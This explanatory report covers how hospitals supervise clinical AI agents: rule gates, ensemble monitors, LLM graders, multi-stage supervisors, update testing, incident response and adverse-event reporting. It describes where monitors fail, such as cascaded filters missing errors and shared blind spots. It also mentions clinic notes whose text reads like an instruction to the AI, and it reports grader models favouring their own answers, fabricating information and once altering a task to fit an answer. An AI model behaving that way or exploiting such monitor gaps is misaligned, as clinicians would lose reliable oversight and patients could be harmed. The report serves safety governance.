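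- review that takes place once the patient has already received the output;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge each output.

Doctronic's second and third phases would fail this test. The draft would still allow them, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, as now. The last item matters most for hospitals because it could apply to a tool even when a doctor is officially in charge of every order. The draft classes a system as autonomous if it treats patients without meaningful review. If the heart-failure doctors had 30 seconds to review each drafted order and couldn't see the latest kidney result, a court might well class the assistant as autonomous, even if a doctor had signed all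 400 orders.

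## Software that supervises clinical AI

Doctors spend most of their review time on the 98% of drafts that contain no serious error. Software could check all 400 drafts first, stop the plainly dangerous ones, and send the doubtful ones to a doctor who has more time to review them. It could use fixed rules that block an action, statistical checks of how much to trust an output, or language models that grade outputs and traces. The supervisory agents that FDA has asked about often combine these methods.

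### Fixed rules that block an action

A fixed rule compares a proposed action with a written condition and gives the same answer every time. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system of such rules designed at Duke. Its language model can propose an action but cannot carry it out. Ordinary software takes a time-stamped copy of the patient's data and runs the proposal through five gates:

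1. Does the agent have permission to do this for this patient?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Does the action follow hospital policy, including any steps that must come first?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and who must sign?

The software then approves the action, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. It records a reason each time.

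For the heart-failure assistant, one rule might block any increase in diuretic if creatinine has risen by more than 0.3 mg/dL since the last dose change. This rule would have stopped the earlier draft for the patient whose creatinine had risen from 1.2 to 1.9 mg/dL, but only if it took the values from the laboratory system rather than the assistant's trace.

*The Missing Layer* (2026) sketches similar rules for a dosing assistant. Every recommendation must cite an approved drug reference, and a contraindication blocks the recommendation and alerts staff. These rules must hold even when a clinic note contains text that reads like an instruction to the AI. Software that only compares values can meet that requirement, whereas a language model might follow that text.

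Vague terms are harder to turn into rules. ClinGuard replaces a term like "unstable circulation" with a measurable criterion, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. When free text needs interpreting, a model interprets it and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, initially 0.9, the software cannot approve the action. When doctors override too many of the resulting alerts, staff adjust the threshold in shadow mode, and clinicians review the change before it goes live.

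Wu and colleagues have run ClinGuard only on past hospital records, and they do not claim that it reduces harm or workload. They also cite a test in which "sentinel agents", which monitor messages between AI agents, intercepted all 162 staged attacks. The test included no harmless messages, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

The main weakness of rules is that someone has to foresee the fault and write the condition correctly. Earlier, the hospital's rule against old results failed because it checked the date of the search instead of the date of the blood test.

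### Five models that vote on brain scans

No simple rule can determine whether a scan shows bleeding. Statistical methods can estimate how much to trust a model's answer, but most need the model's training data or internal numbers, which makers of commercial products rarely share. Stanford's *Ensemble Monitoring Model* (EMM) needs only the scan and the product's answer. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested EMM on software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

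The Stanford team trained five image models of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public competition. Each model independently classifies each new scan as positive or negative. The EMM counts how many of the five results match the commercial product's result and converts that count into a confidence level, using thresholds the team set with advice from radiologists.

| Product's answer | More confidence | Unchanged | Less confidence |
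|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| No bleed | All five agree | One to four agree | None agree |

When confidence is low, the radiologist can set the product's answer aside and read the scan in the usual way.

The team tested the EMM on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed. The results below are for an FDA-cleared product.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
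|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the product in 77% of the cases the product got wrong. But disagreement alone would be a poor sign of error, because the product was right in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

The 138 cases in which the product and all five models were wrong matter more. In 117 of them, all six systems missed a bleed, usually a very faint one. Those 117 made up 12% of the scans that all six called clear, where a radiologist would have felt safest. In an ordinary clinic the share would be much lower, about 1% if only 5% of scans showed a bleed.

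Whether the alerts are worth having also depends on how common bleeds are. In the next table, the gain is the relative improvement in accuracy after a radiologist reviews the low-confidence cases, and false alarms are reviews of answers that were already right.

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" answers: gain | False alarms | "No bleed" answers: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
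| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Alerts on "bleed" answers helped everywhere. They helped most where bleeds were rare, because about half of the product's "bleed" answers are wrong in those settings. Alerts on "no bleed" answers clearly helped only where bleeds were common. All the gains are upper limits, since Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error.

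The EMM also takes work to set up, because each new use needs its own models and labelled images. Its performance levelled off only after about 10,000 training scans. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the EMM performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

The heart-failure clinic could use the same method to check whether the assistant is right about fluid on an X-ray. The method is much less suited to checking the dose. Five models could vote on whether to raise it, but if they all received the same outdated creatinine result, they would probably all agree even if they were wrong.

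### Language models as graders

A language model can grade free text, such as the assistant's explanation of a dose, or read a whole trace. It usually works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria like the one CliniCARE-Bench uses to score traces.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict test for rubrics. Clinicians compared several AI-written notes for the same visit, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A model then used the rubric to grade both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. For example, a rubric would fail if the best note scored 78, 84 and 86 and the worst scored 40, 52 and 79. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

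The team also had a model write rubrics, at roughly a thousandth of the cost of clinicians' rubrics. Ranking notes with a model's rubric and a clinician's gave results about as similar as ranking them with two clinicians' rubrics, partly because later versions of the software scored so well that there was little left to rank. The study comes largely from Canvas Medical, which makes the software being graded. It tested whether notes were faithful to the visit, but not whether treatment was right.

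#### How well graders agree with clinicians

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when errors are rare. A grader that passed all 400 of the assistant's drafts would agree with the cardiologists on 98% of them and catch none of the eight serious errors. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

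The grader that passes everything has an observed agreement of 98%, and the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so its kappa is 0. A grader that flagged 80% of the errors and 5% of the sound drafts would have a lower observed agreement, about 95%, but a higher kappa of 0.36.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of LLM graders. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies they compared on that measure, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. Graders did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) supports this. Its graders did tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a conversation. When a clinician checked them, at least 95% of what they picked out was correct, and they found at least 96% of what they should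 have.

The choice of reference standard can greatly change the result. One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Two physicians' ratings also commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff.

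*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fairest comparisons because it measured physicians in almost the same way as the models. Ten physicians and nine models marked short AI answers to exam-style questions. The best model reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, while a single physician averaged 0.709 against the other nine. However, all the raters were given the correct answers, which no one reviewing a live diuretic order would have.

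There is little evidence on treatment decisions, which were the subject of only eight of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. Most of the evidence they found came from past cases or benchmarks.

#### Known faults

AI models that grade answers tend to favour their own. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five models marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. Most also favoured answers by related models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using a grader from a different model family.

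Models that grade clinical answers rarely decline to judge, so a clinic cannot rely on them to pass doubtful cases to a person. The typical physician declined to mark 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of those to the hardest. Seven of the nine models declined no more than about 0.5% overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never declined.

Li and colleagues also report that graders give higher scores to fluent, confident or well-organised text even when it is wrong, and that a small change in the prompt can make them stricter or more lenient. Graders also fabricate information. One, asked to check a matching task, changed the task to fit the answer. Another had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts slightly. That result is worrying for dosing, where a safe draft and a dangerous one may differ by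 a single digit.

Missing context is probably the most serious fault for the heart-failure assistant. If the grader receives only a draft that cites a creatinine of 1.2 and a trace that contains the same number, the two match and the draft passes. The grader has to search the patient record to find the error. Only six of the 134 studies gave the grader a way to retrieve evidence such as guidelines or patient records.

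### What 26 flags a week achieve

Suppose the hospital adds a supervisor that flags 80% of the assistant's serious errors and 5% of its sound drafts. These rates, like the others in this example, are assumptions. Each week the supervisor would flag, on average, 6.4 of the eight serious errors and 19.6 of the 392 sound drafts, so about a quarter of its 26 flags would be serious errors.

Reviewing only the flagged cases, at three minutes each, takes 1.3 hours a week. A reviewer who catches 60% of the flagged errors stops 3.8 a week. Reviewing every case would take 20 hours and stop 4.8. Reviewing only the flagged cases therefore saves almost 19 hours a week but lets through about one more error.

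The hospital could spend some of the saved time on the flagged cases. The table is based on the assumption that a doctor who spends ten minutes on a review and opens the laboratory system catches 90% of flagged errors.

| Who reviews what | Hours a week | Errors stopped each week | Errors that get through each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases only, 3 minutes each | 1.3 | 3.8 | 216 |
| Flagged cases only, 10 minutes each | 4.3 | 5.8 | 116 |
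| Flagged cases for 10 minutes, all others for 3 | 23 | 6.7 | 67 |

The last arrangement is best for a drug that can injure the kidneys, because it takes only three hours more than ordinary review and misses far fewer errors. But it depends on doctors checking unflagged drafts as carefully as before, and they may not. In breast screening, readers found fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. If doctors caught only 30% of the unflagged errors instead of 60%, the total number of errors caught would fall to 6.2 a week.

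False flags are a problem even at low rates. If the supervisor flagged 10% of sound drafts instead of 5%, it would raise 46 flags a week, and only one in seven would be real. Improving the assistant would also lower the share of flags that are real. With two serious errors a week instead of eight, and 5% of sound drafts flagged, about one flag in 13 would be real. Doctors might then stop taking flags seriously just as errors became harder to find.

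### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The largest test of a supervisor for clinical agents is likely to come from ARPA-H, the US health research agency. ARPA-H launched its ADVOCATE programme on 13 January (American Hospital Association, 2026). The agency says the programme will cost $62.7 million over four years, including up to $33.7 million in the first.

Three teams are building agents that talk to heart-failure patients between visits:

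- Atman Health combines a voice interface with a decision engine that follows published evidence.
- Tempus AI is extending its patient app, Olivia, to analyse a patient's condition more deeply when it detects a meaningful change.
- Updoc, whose cleared product also confines the language model to conversation, uses rules written by clinicians to check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.

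Stanford is building the supervisor, which will monitor these agents once they are in use. It works in three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. An outlier filter looks for unusual cases, a set of rules screens for known problems, and an auditing agent investigates in depth and explains its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work for any disease, so that hospitals can later use it on other agents.

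This order keeps costs down because the expensive audit need not run on every case. But if each stage sends only suspicious cases to the next, later stages can't catch an error that an earlier one missed. If each of the three stages caught 90% of the errors that reached it, only 73% of errors would be caught by all three. The draft based on an old creatinine might never reach the auditing agent, because 80 mg of furosemide is an ordinary dose and the old value breaks no rule. Sending the auditing agent some cases at random would show how often earlier stages miss such errors.

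Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, expected the supervisory agent to be harder to develop than the clinical agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. He also hoped it would be open source, though the programme does not require this. In the same article, the head of the American Medical Association warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. A supervisory agent alone would not meet that objection, because it is not a physician.

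The agent teams must submit an application to FDA within 24 months of their awards (by about autumn 2028). Duke will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente will run them in shadow mode and then in randomised trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the independent evaluator. No performance results are available yet for the agents or the supervisor.

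### PRECISE-AI and automatic repair

ARPA-H also funds a programme whose tools, described in *PRECISE-AI*, would detect when a clinical model has become less accurate, find the cause and correct it "without the need for human oversight". PRECISE-AI would track a model's accuracy over time, whereas ADVOCATE's supervisor looks for unsafe recommendations as agents make them. PRECISE-AI is therefore closer to the drift tests that hospitals run on models' inputs and outputs, with automatic repair added.

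Detecting a decline is the more promising half. One part of the programme aims to work out the right answer for each patient automatically from hospital data, which would remove much of the labour from audits. Other parts cover communicating a model's uncertainty to clinicians, sharing data between institutions, and independently checking the results.

Automatic correction is riskier because a model's measured accuracy can also fall when staff prevent the outcomes it predicted. A tool that then corrected the model would train it to stop warning about the patients it was helping. Lowering a mammography tool's recall rate after a scanner upgrade is a simpler repair, but someone should confirm that the tool still finds the cancers. The hospital could let software suspend the heart-failure assistant's drafting but should leave any change in dosing to people.

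### Shared blind spots

A supervisor adds little protection if it misses the same errors as the agent and the doctor. In the earlier example of a second reader, three of the eight weekly errors were not visible on the screen. If the assistant never retrieved the results that would reveal them, a supervisor that reads only the draft and the trace would pass all three to the doctor without flagging them.

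Adding more models may not help. Philipp and colleagues searched for the combination of graders that agreed best with the physicians. Their best group of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for the best single model.

It is also hard to find out how independent two products are. When the Stanford team tested the EMM on an open-source bleed detector, they trained the detector on one half of the competition scans and the EMM on the other. They could not do this for the commercial product and do not know whether its maker used the same scans. A hospital should therefore ask each supplier which foundation model it uses, and the contract clause on notice of model changes should cover the supervisor too. If the assistant and its supervisor moved to the same model, the hospital could lose much of its protection without any visible change.

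Separate data sources help even more than separate models. The review screen's direct query for the newest creatinine would catch errors that five language models reading the same trace would miss. ADVOCATE does at least have different teams building the agents and the supervisor. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, teams that wanted to build both had to submit separate, "technically independent" proposals, and Stanford is not building any of the three agents.

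### Who checks the supervisor

Missed errors are much harder for the hospital to count than false flags, which are easy to count because a doctor reads every one. The supervisor in the example misses 1.6 errors a week among 374 unflagged drafts, so the weekly audit of 50 random drafts would find one only about every five weeks.

The hospital could get a faster answer by running 100 drafts with known serious errors through a test copy of the supervisor. If it flagged 80 of them, its true detection rate for errors of that kind would be within about 8 percentage points of 80%. Many of the drafts should contain errors that people found and the supervisor missed, because errors it has already caught would make it look better than it is. The test also needs sound drafts, to avoid the flaw in the sentinel agents' trial.

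Li and colleagues recommend running a grader in silent mode on live cases before anyone relies on it. Once it is in use, they want logs, a record of versions, checks for drift and periodic revalidation. The clinical agent needs much the same controls. At some point a person has to compare the software's verdicts with independently established answers, because a third AI system assigned to watch the grader would need checking too.

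Outside evaluators can do some of this work for many hospitals at once. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), which leads one of ADVOCATE's hospital groups, plans to evaluate both the supervisory agents and the agents they supervise. For radiology, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues suggest that the American College of Radiology could make real-time monitoring part of its accreditation of AI tools. They also want suppliers to share the work, because many hospitals could not build supervisory software themselves.

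The supervisor's records also need protection, since investigators will rely on them after an injury. In ClinGuard, each log entry contains a checksum of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This makes such changes detectable but does not prevent them, and the chain alone cannot reveal that someone with enough access has deleted the latest entries.

Supervising software can also stop working. If its connection to the record system failed, it would produce no flags, and the clinic might assume the drafts had no errors. Every morning, the hospital should send the software a draft with a known error. If no flag appears, the hospital should hold that day's drafts for a full human review.

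## Updates, incidents and taking a system out of use

Many faults follow deliberate changes. For example, a mammography upgrade tripled an AI tool's recall rate. Such changes are routine. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. The heart-failure assistant can change in several ways, and the clinic may not hear about all of them.

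| Who makes the change | Example | How the clinic can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A retrained X-ray component | Notice under the contract |
| Foundation model's developer | New weights behind the same model name | Notice from the manufacturer, or a shift in repeated test results |
| Hospital IT department | A record search that returns results in a different order | A shared calendar of system changes |
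| Whoever maintains the prompt | A new instruction to shorten explanations | A log of prompt versions |

Prompt edits need testing too, because one new sentence can affect every case. Changes that a predetermined change control plan allows also need testing, because the FDA authorises them without seeing the hospital's records.

### Testing a change before release

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that counts and measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT that are sometimes cancer. Staff noticed discrepancies soon after the update and compared the two versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

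The comparison does not show which version was right, and the new one may have found real nodules the old one missed. But doctors judge nodules partly by growth. If the old version measured last year's scan and the new one measures today's, a nodule can seem to grow when only the software has changed. The department would need to remeasure the old scan with the new version.

Staff could have found this problem before release with very little work. If an update affects one patient in five, a test on 20 stored scans has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Rarer faults need a longer process. For the heart-failure assistant, it might run as follows:

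1. *Notice.* The manufacturer says what will change and when, and supplies its own test results. The College suggests asking suppliers whether they retest performance after each update.
2. *Fixed test set.* The clinic runs the old and new versions on 100 past cases for which cardiologists have agreed on acceptable doses.
3. *Shadow run.* Both versions process a week's 400 live cases, with the new drafts hidden. If their doses differ in 40 cases, a cardiologist can judge those in under seven hours.
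4. *Staged release.* One of the four clinics uses the new version for two weeks before the others do.
5. *Rollback.* The hospital returns to the old version if results cross a preset limit.

A fault that occurs in one case in 400 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the shadow week. With a staged release, it would then affect a live case about once a month instead of once a week. The shadow comparison also misses errors that both versions make, so the weekly audit has to continue.

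Rolling back to an earlier version does not cancel orders that doctors have already signed, or remove notes that the new version saved in the agent's memory. The old version may not work with an upgraded record system, and the foundation model's developer may have withdrawn the old model. The hospital should practise a rollback in a test copy of the system before it needs one.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

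The fixed test set can also reveal an unannounced change in the foundation model. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the assistant sometimes proposes different doses for the same case even when nothing has changed.

Suppose the clinic runs each of its 100 test cases 20 times to find the dose the assistant usually proposes, and 6% of runs propose a different one. A weekly run of the whole set would then produce about six unusual doses, and 12 or more only 1.7% of the time. If the developer replaces the model and the share of unusual doses rises to 15%, the weekly run has an 84% chance of producing at least 12.

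Comparing each week's run only with the previous week's would work less well because both contain random departures. Two runs of an unchanged assistant could differ in as many as 11 cases on average. Counting serious errors would also be less sensitive. If the serious error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, 100 cases would contain four such errors on average instead of two, but an unchanged assistant makes four or more in about one run in seven.

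A cardiologist still has to review the cases in which the dose changed, because the new doses may be no worse. The test set also uses stored records, so it can miss a change in the live record system.

### Canvas Medical's seven versions

Canvas Medical, which makes electronic health record software, has tested an agent called Hyperscribe in this way. Hyperscribe turns the conversation during a visit into notes and structured chart updates, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) ran seven versions on the same 823 cases. Each version wrote ten notes per case, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's. A language model then scored the notes using the clinician-written rubrics from Canvas's grading study.

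| Main change in the version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored at or below |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

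The first three engineering changes barely changed the median, and the 11-point jump coincided with newer foundation models. The test set therefore clearly registered a model change, though the team knew about this one and it was an improvement. The test set was also useful for checking cost-saving changes. Using smaller models for simpler steps cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without lowering the median.

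A median of 95% means that half the notes earned at least 95% of their rubric points. A quarter of the last version's notes scored 80% or less, and the wide spread of scores implies that some did very badly. A dangerous error in 2% of notes would hardly change the median. The clinicians also found it hard to write rubric criteria for treatment plans, where a mistake could do the most harm, so the scores are least reliable there.

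Canvas funded the work, and its staff or contractors led it. The team tested every version on the same cases, so some later gains could come from fitting the software to those cases. The scores don't measure patient outcomes.

Feedback from live use is only a partial check. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September 2025 to 30% in December, but there were only 107 comments, all from early adopters, and the share of comments reporting errors doesn't measure how often errors occur. The team cited the mixing of data between patients, whose cause was still unclear, as an example of a problem that needed longer research. Good average scores don't justify keeping an agent running after a fault like that.

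Repeating such a test is fairly cheap once the answers exist. Testing each new version cost Canvas about $3,600 in computing, whereas clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics. At 20 minutes a case, a clinic with 100 test cases might need about 33 hours of cardiologists' time, plus some upkeep.

### An incident, hour by hour

In a hypothetical example, the hospital upgrades its record system on a Sunday night, and the laboratory search starts returning the oldest results first instead of the newest. The heart-failure assistant reads only the first five results, so it misses the newest creatinine for anyone with more than five. No tool call fails, and the clinic has not yet built a review screen that fetches the newest value directly, so the problem goes unnoticed until a pharmacist spots it on Thursday.

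| Time | Action | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Questions a signed order for 80 mg of furosemide, because the draft cites a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and the newest result is 1.9 | Pharmacist |
| 9:15 | Cancels the order, phones the patient and pauses drafting at that clinic | Signing doctor |
| 9:30 | Stops deletion of traces, saves the current settings and asks the supplier to keep its logs | Record-system engineer |
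| 10:00 | Finds the same fault in three of ten other traces | Record-system engineer |
| 10:10 | Suspends drafting at all four clinics and withdraws unsigned drafts | Lead cardiologist |
| 12:30 | Finishes a list of affected patients | Engineer and nurse lead |
| 13:00 | Starts phoning patients, most urgent first | Nurses and doctors |
| 16:30 | Reports to the supplier and the hospital's safety office | Quality manager |

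The engineer saves the evidence before anyone restarts or repairs the software. A restart can erase temporary logs, and a repair can remove the fault that investigators need to reproduce.

#### Finding the patients

The assistant has drafted 252 orders since the upgrade. The engineer compares the creatinine value in each trace with the newest value the laboratory system held at the time. In 84 drafts the assistant used an old value, and in 20 of those the newer value would have changed the dose. Doctors corrected eight of these 20 before signing. The pharmacy stops five of the other 12, including the first, which leaves seven patients taking a wrong dose.

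The clinic calls all seven patients in for blood tests that afternoon. The search should also cover the week before the upgrade, because the upgrade has not yet been confirmed as the cause. If the same fault appears in that week, the list is missing patients.

#### Deciding whether to suspend

At this rate, doctors would sign about four wrong orders for every further day of drafting. They can work without drafts, but if each case then takes ten minutes instead of three, 80 cases a day would add about nine hours of work, or just under an hour for each of ten doctors. The clinic should therefore suspend drafting at 10:10, without waiting to learn the cause.

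It could instead keep the assistant running for patients with few laboratory results. That would be reasonable once the engineer has confirmed the cause, but on Thursday morning the cause is still unconfirmed.

#### Reporting, investigating and restoring

One of the seven patients has a kidney injury that needs hospital treatment, so the legal reporting deadlines start. The hospital should report before it knows the cause. The supplier may have other customers with the same record system. The College suggests asking suppliers in advance whether they collate incidents from all their sites and tell customers about them. It also keeps a registry that British departments can use to find others with the same AI tool.

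On Friday the engineer reruns the 20 cases in a test copy with the old sort order, and the doses come out right. That confirms the immediate cause, but three other things went wrong. The IT department had not listed the upgrade as a change to the assistant. The morning check passed because its test patient had only three laboratory results. Doctors signed 12 of the 20 wrong drafts.

Fixing only the sort order before restarting the assistant would leave those weaknesses unaddressed. The clinic should also make the assistant request the newest result by date, give the test patient a longer history, add the 20 cases to the fixed test set and show the newest creatinine on the review screen. The shadow run can then be short, because about 27 cases a day would meet the conditions that trigger the fault. After that, drafting resumes at one clinic before the others.

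### Who may switch the system off

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to settle how they will make these decisions before they introduce a tool. They can then run drills to test whether the arrangement works.

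At the heart-failure clinic, any doctor, nurse or pharmacist should be able to pause drafting at one site without permission. The lead cardiologist or a named deputy, one of whom is always reachable, can suspend it everywhere. Restarting it should require both the cardiologist and the engineer. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless pause adds less than an hour a day to each doctor's work, while pausing too late can lead to patients being injured. Nobody should face criticism for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

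The hospital should be able to suspend the assistant without the supplier's help. It can do this by withdrawing the assistant's permission to write to the ordering system, which blocks new draft orders whatever the assistant does. Staff also have to remove the drafts already waiting, because a doctor could still sign one after the suspension.

Without the assistant, doctors open the laboratory system themselves and apply the hospital's dosing protocol. Nurses put the day's patients with breathlessness or falling kidney function first, and postpone routine reviews of stable patients if necessary. This plan fails if doctors have forgotten how to work out a dose or staff no longer know where to find patients' weights. An afternoon without the assistant every few months would reveal both problems.

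Permanent withdrawal takes more work than a pause. The hospital has to close the agent's accounts, remove its saved memory from live use and tell staff which tasks they are taking back. It also needs the agent's traces in a format it can read without the supplier's software, because a complaint may come after the contract has ended.

### What national records show and miss

The kidney injury at the hospital would become one entry in MAUDE, FDA's public database of adverse event reports. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Home blood glucose monitors and laboratory systems that identify microbes account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, but in their own breakdown the four largest product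 categories account for only 82%.

By either figure, the reports contain little information about most AI devices. Products with many reports are not necessarily worse, since their makers may report more diligently. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

The reports are often incomplete, too. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 73% did not include whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. If a report about the heart-failure assistant had no date, it could be impossible to work out which version drafted the order.

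About 91% of the reports were classed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. The category suits a glucose meter that gives a wrong reading, but not a model that gradually becomes less accurate for one group of patients. Two reports were classed as deaths, but nothing in the accompanying text of either indicated that the device was to blame.

Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, although a recall can mean a software correction rather than a withdrawal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) up to August 2024, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Reports about recalled devices most often involved problems with how people used them, ahead of software and output problems.

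Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A hospital that watched only those sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. Recalls were less common for devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than for those without one (7.8%), though the difference became much less certain after adjustment for other features.

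A separate study linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The two studies used different device lists and cut-off dates, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Both mostly predate clinical agents.

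#### Why an AI error often leaves no report

An error is reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the software and decides that it is worth reporting. Suppose that the assistant makes 416 serious errors in a year and 166 take effect, the earlier estimate for doctors who catch 60%. If one in ten of those 166 causes a serious injury, staff trace half of the injuries to the dose, and they suspect the assistant in a quarter of those cases, the hospital will file about two reports for the 416 errors.

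Errors that doctors catch are even less visible. Of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices cited in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. The heart-failure doctors in the example catch about 250 errors a year, more than they miss, so a complete record would contain far more near misses than injuries.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey was small and did not measure how often errors occur. But if about a third of people in these roles can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, a low number of reports is poor evidence that a system is safe.

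### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology. In August 2026 it added a pathway for reporting AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it sends a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

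The network fills two gaps in the federal rules by accepting reports of near misses and covering tools that FDA may not regulate, such as software that writes clinical notes. However, reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports will depend on staff's time and willingness to report as well as on the number of errors.

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that FDA had also awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit American hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of their data. Kang (2026), in a Chinese-language news report, adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. The results will go into public dashboards for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals.

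This could give FDA data on use, which MAUDE lacks, as well as on failures. It is not an enforcement scheme, though, and the dashboards will not be ready for some time. Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their AI better than most. For a product like the heart-failure assistant, the data's usefulness will depend heavily on whether ECRI records the software and model versions behind each result. A foundation model could change several times in 12 months, and a yearly average could hide a bad version that ran for three weeks.
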